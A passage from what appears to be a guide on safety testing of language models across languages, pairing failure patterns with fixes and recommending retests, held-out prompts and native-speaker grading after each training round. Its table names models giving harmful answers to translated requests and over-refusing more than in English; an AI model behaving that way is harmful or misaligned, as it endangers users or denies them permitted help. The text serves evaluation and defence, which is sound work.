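| Coherent but harmful replies to translated requests | Add translated safety data, with matching harmless requests |
| Good results on translated requests but not on local ones | Commission natively written data |
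| More harmful answers and more over-refusal than in English | Train on pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests |
| Failures that retraining cannot fix before release | Add a filter, or withhold the riskiest functions in that language |

After every training round, including rounds on harmless data, the developer should repeat the tests in English, in the languages of the new data and in a few languages the round did not include. The results from Hawkins and colleagues justify testing all three groups. Using the same requests before and after makes small changes easier to detect, but the developer also needs unseen requests in case the training data came to resemble the test. A general knowledge test in several languages would catch losses like the one Qin and colleagues saw after ordinary fine-tuning. Native speakers should also grade a fresh sample of replies, since a grader calibrated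 on the old model's replies may misjudge the new ones.
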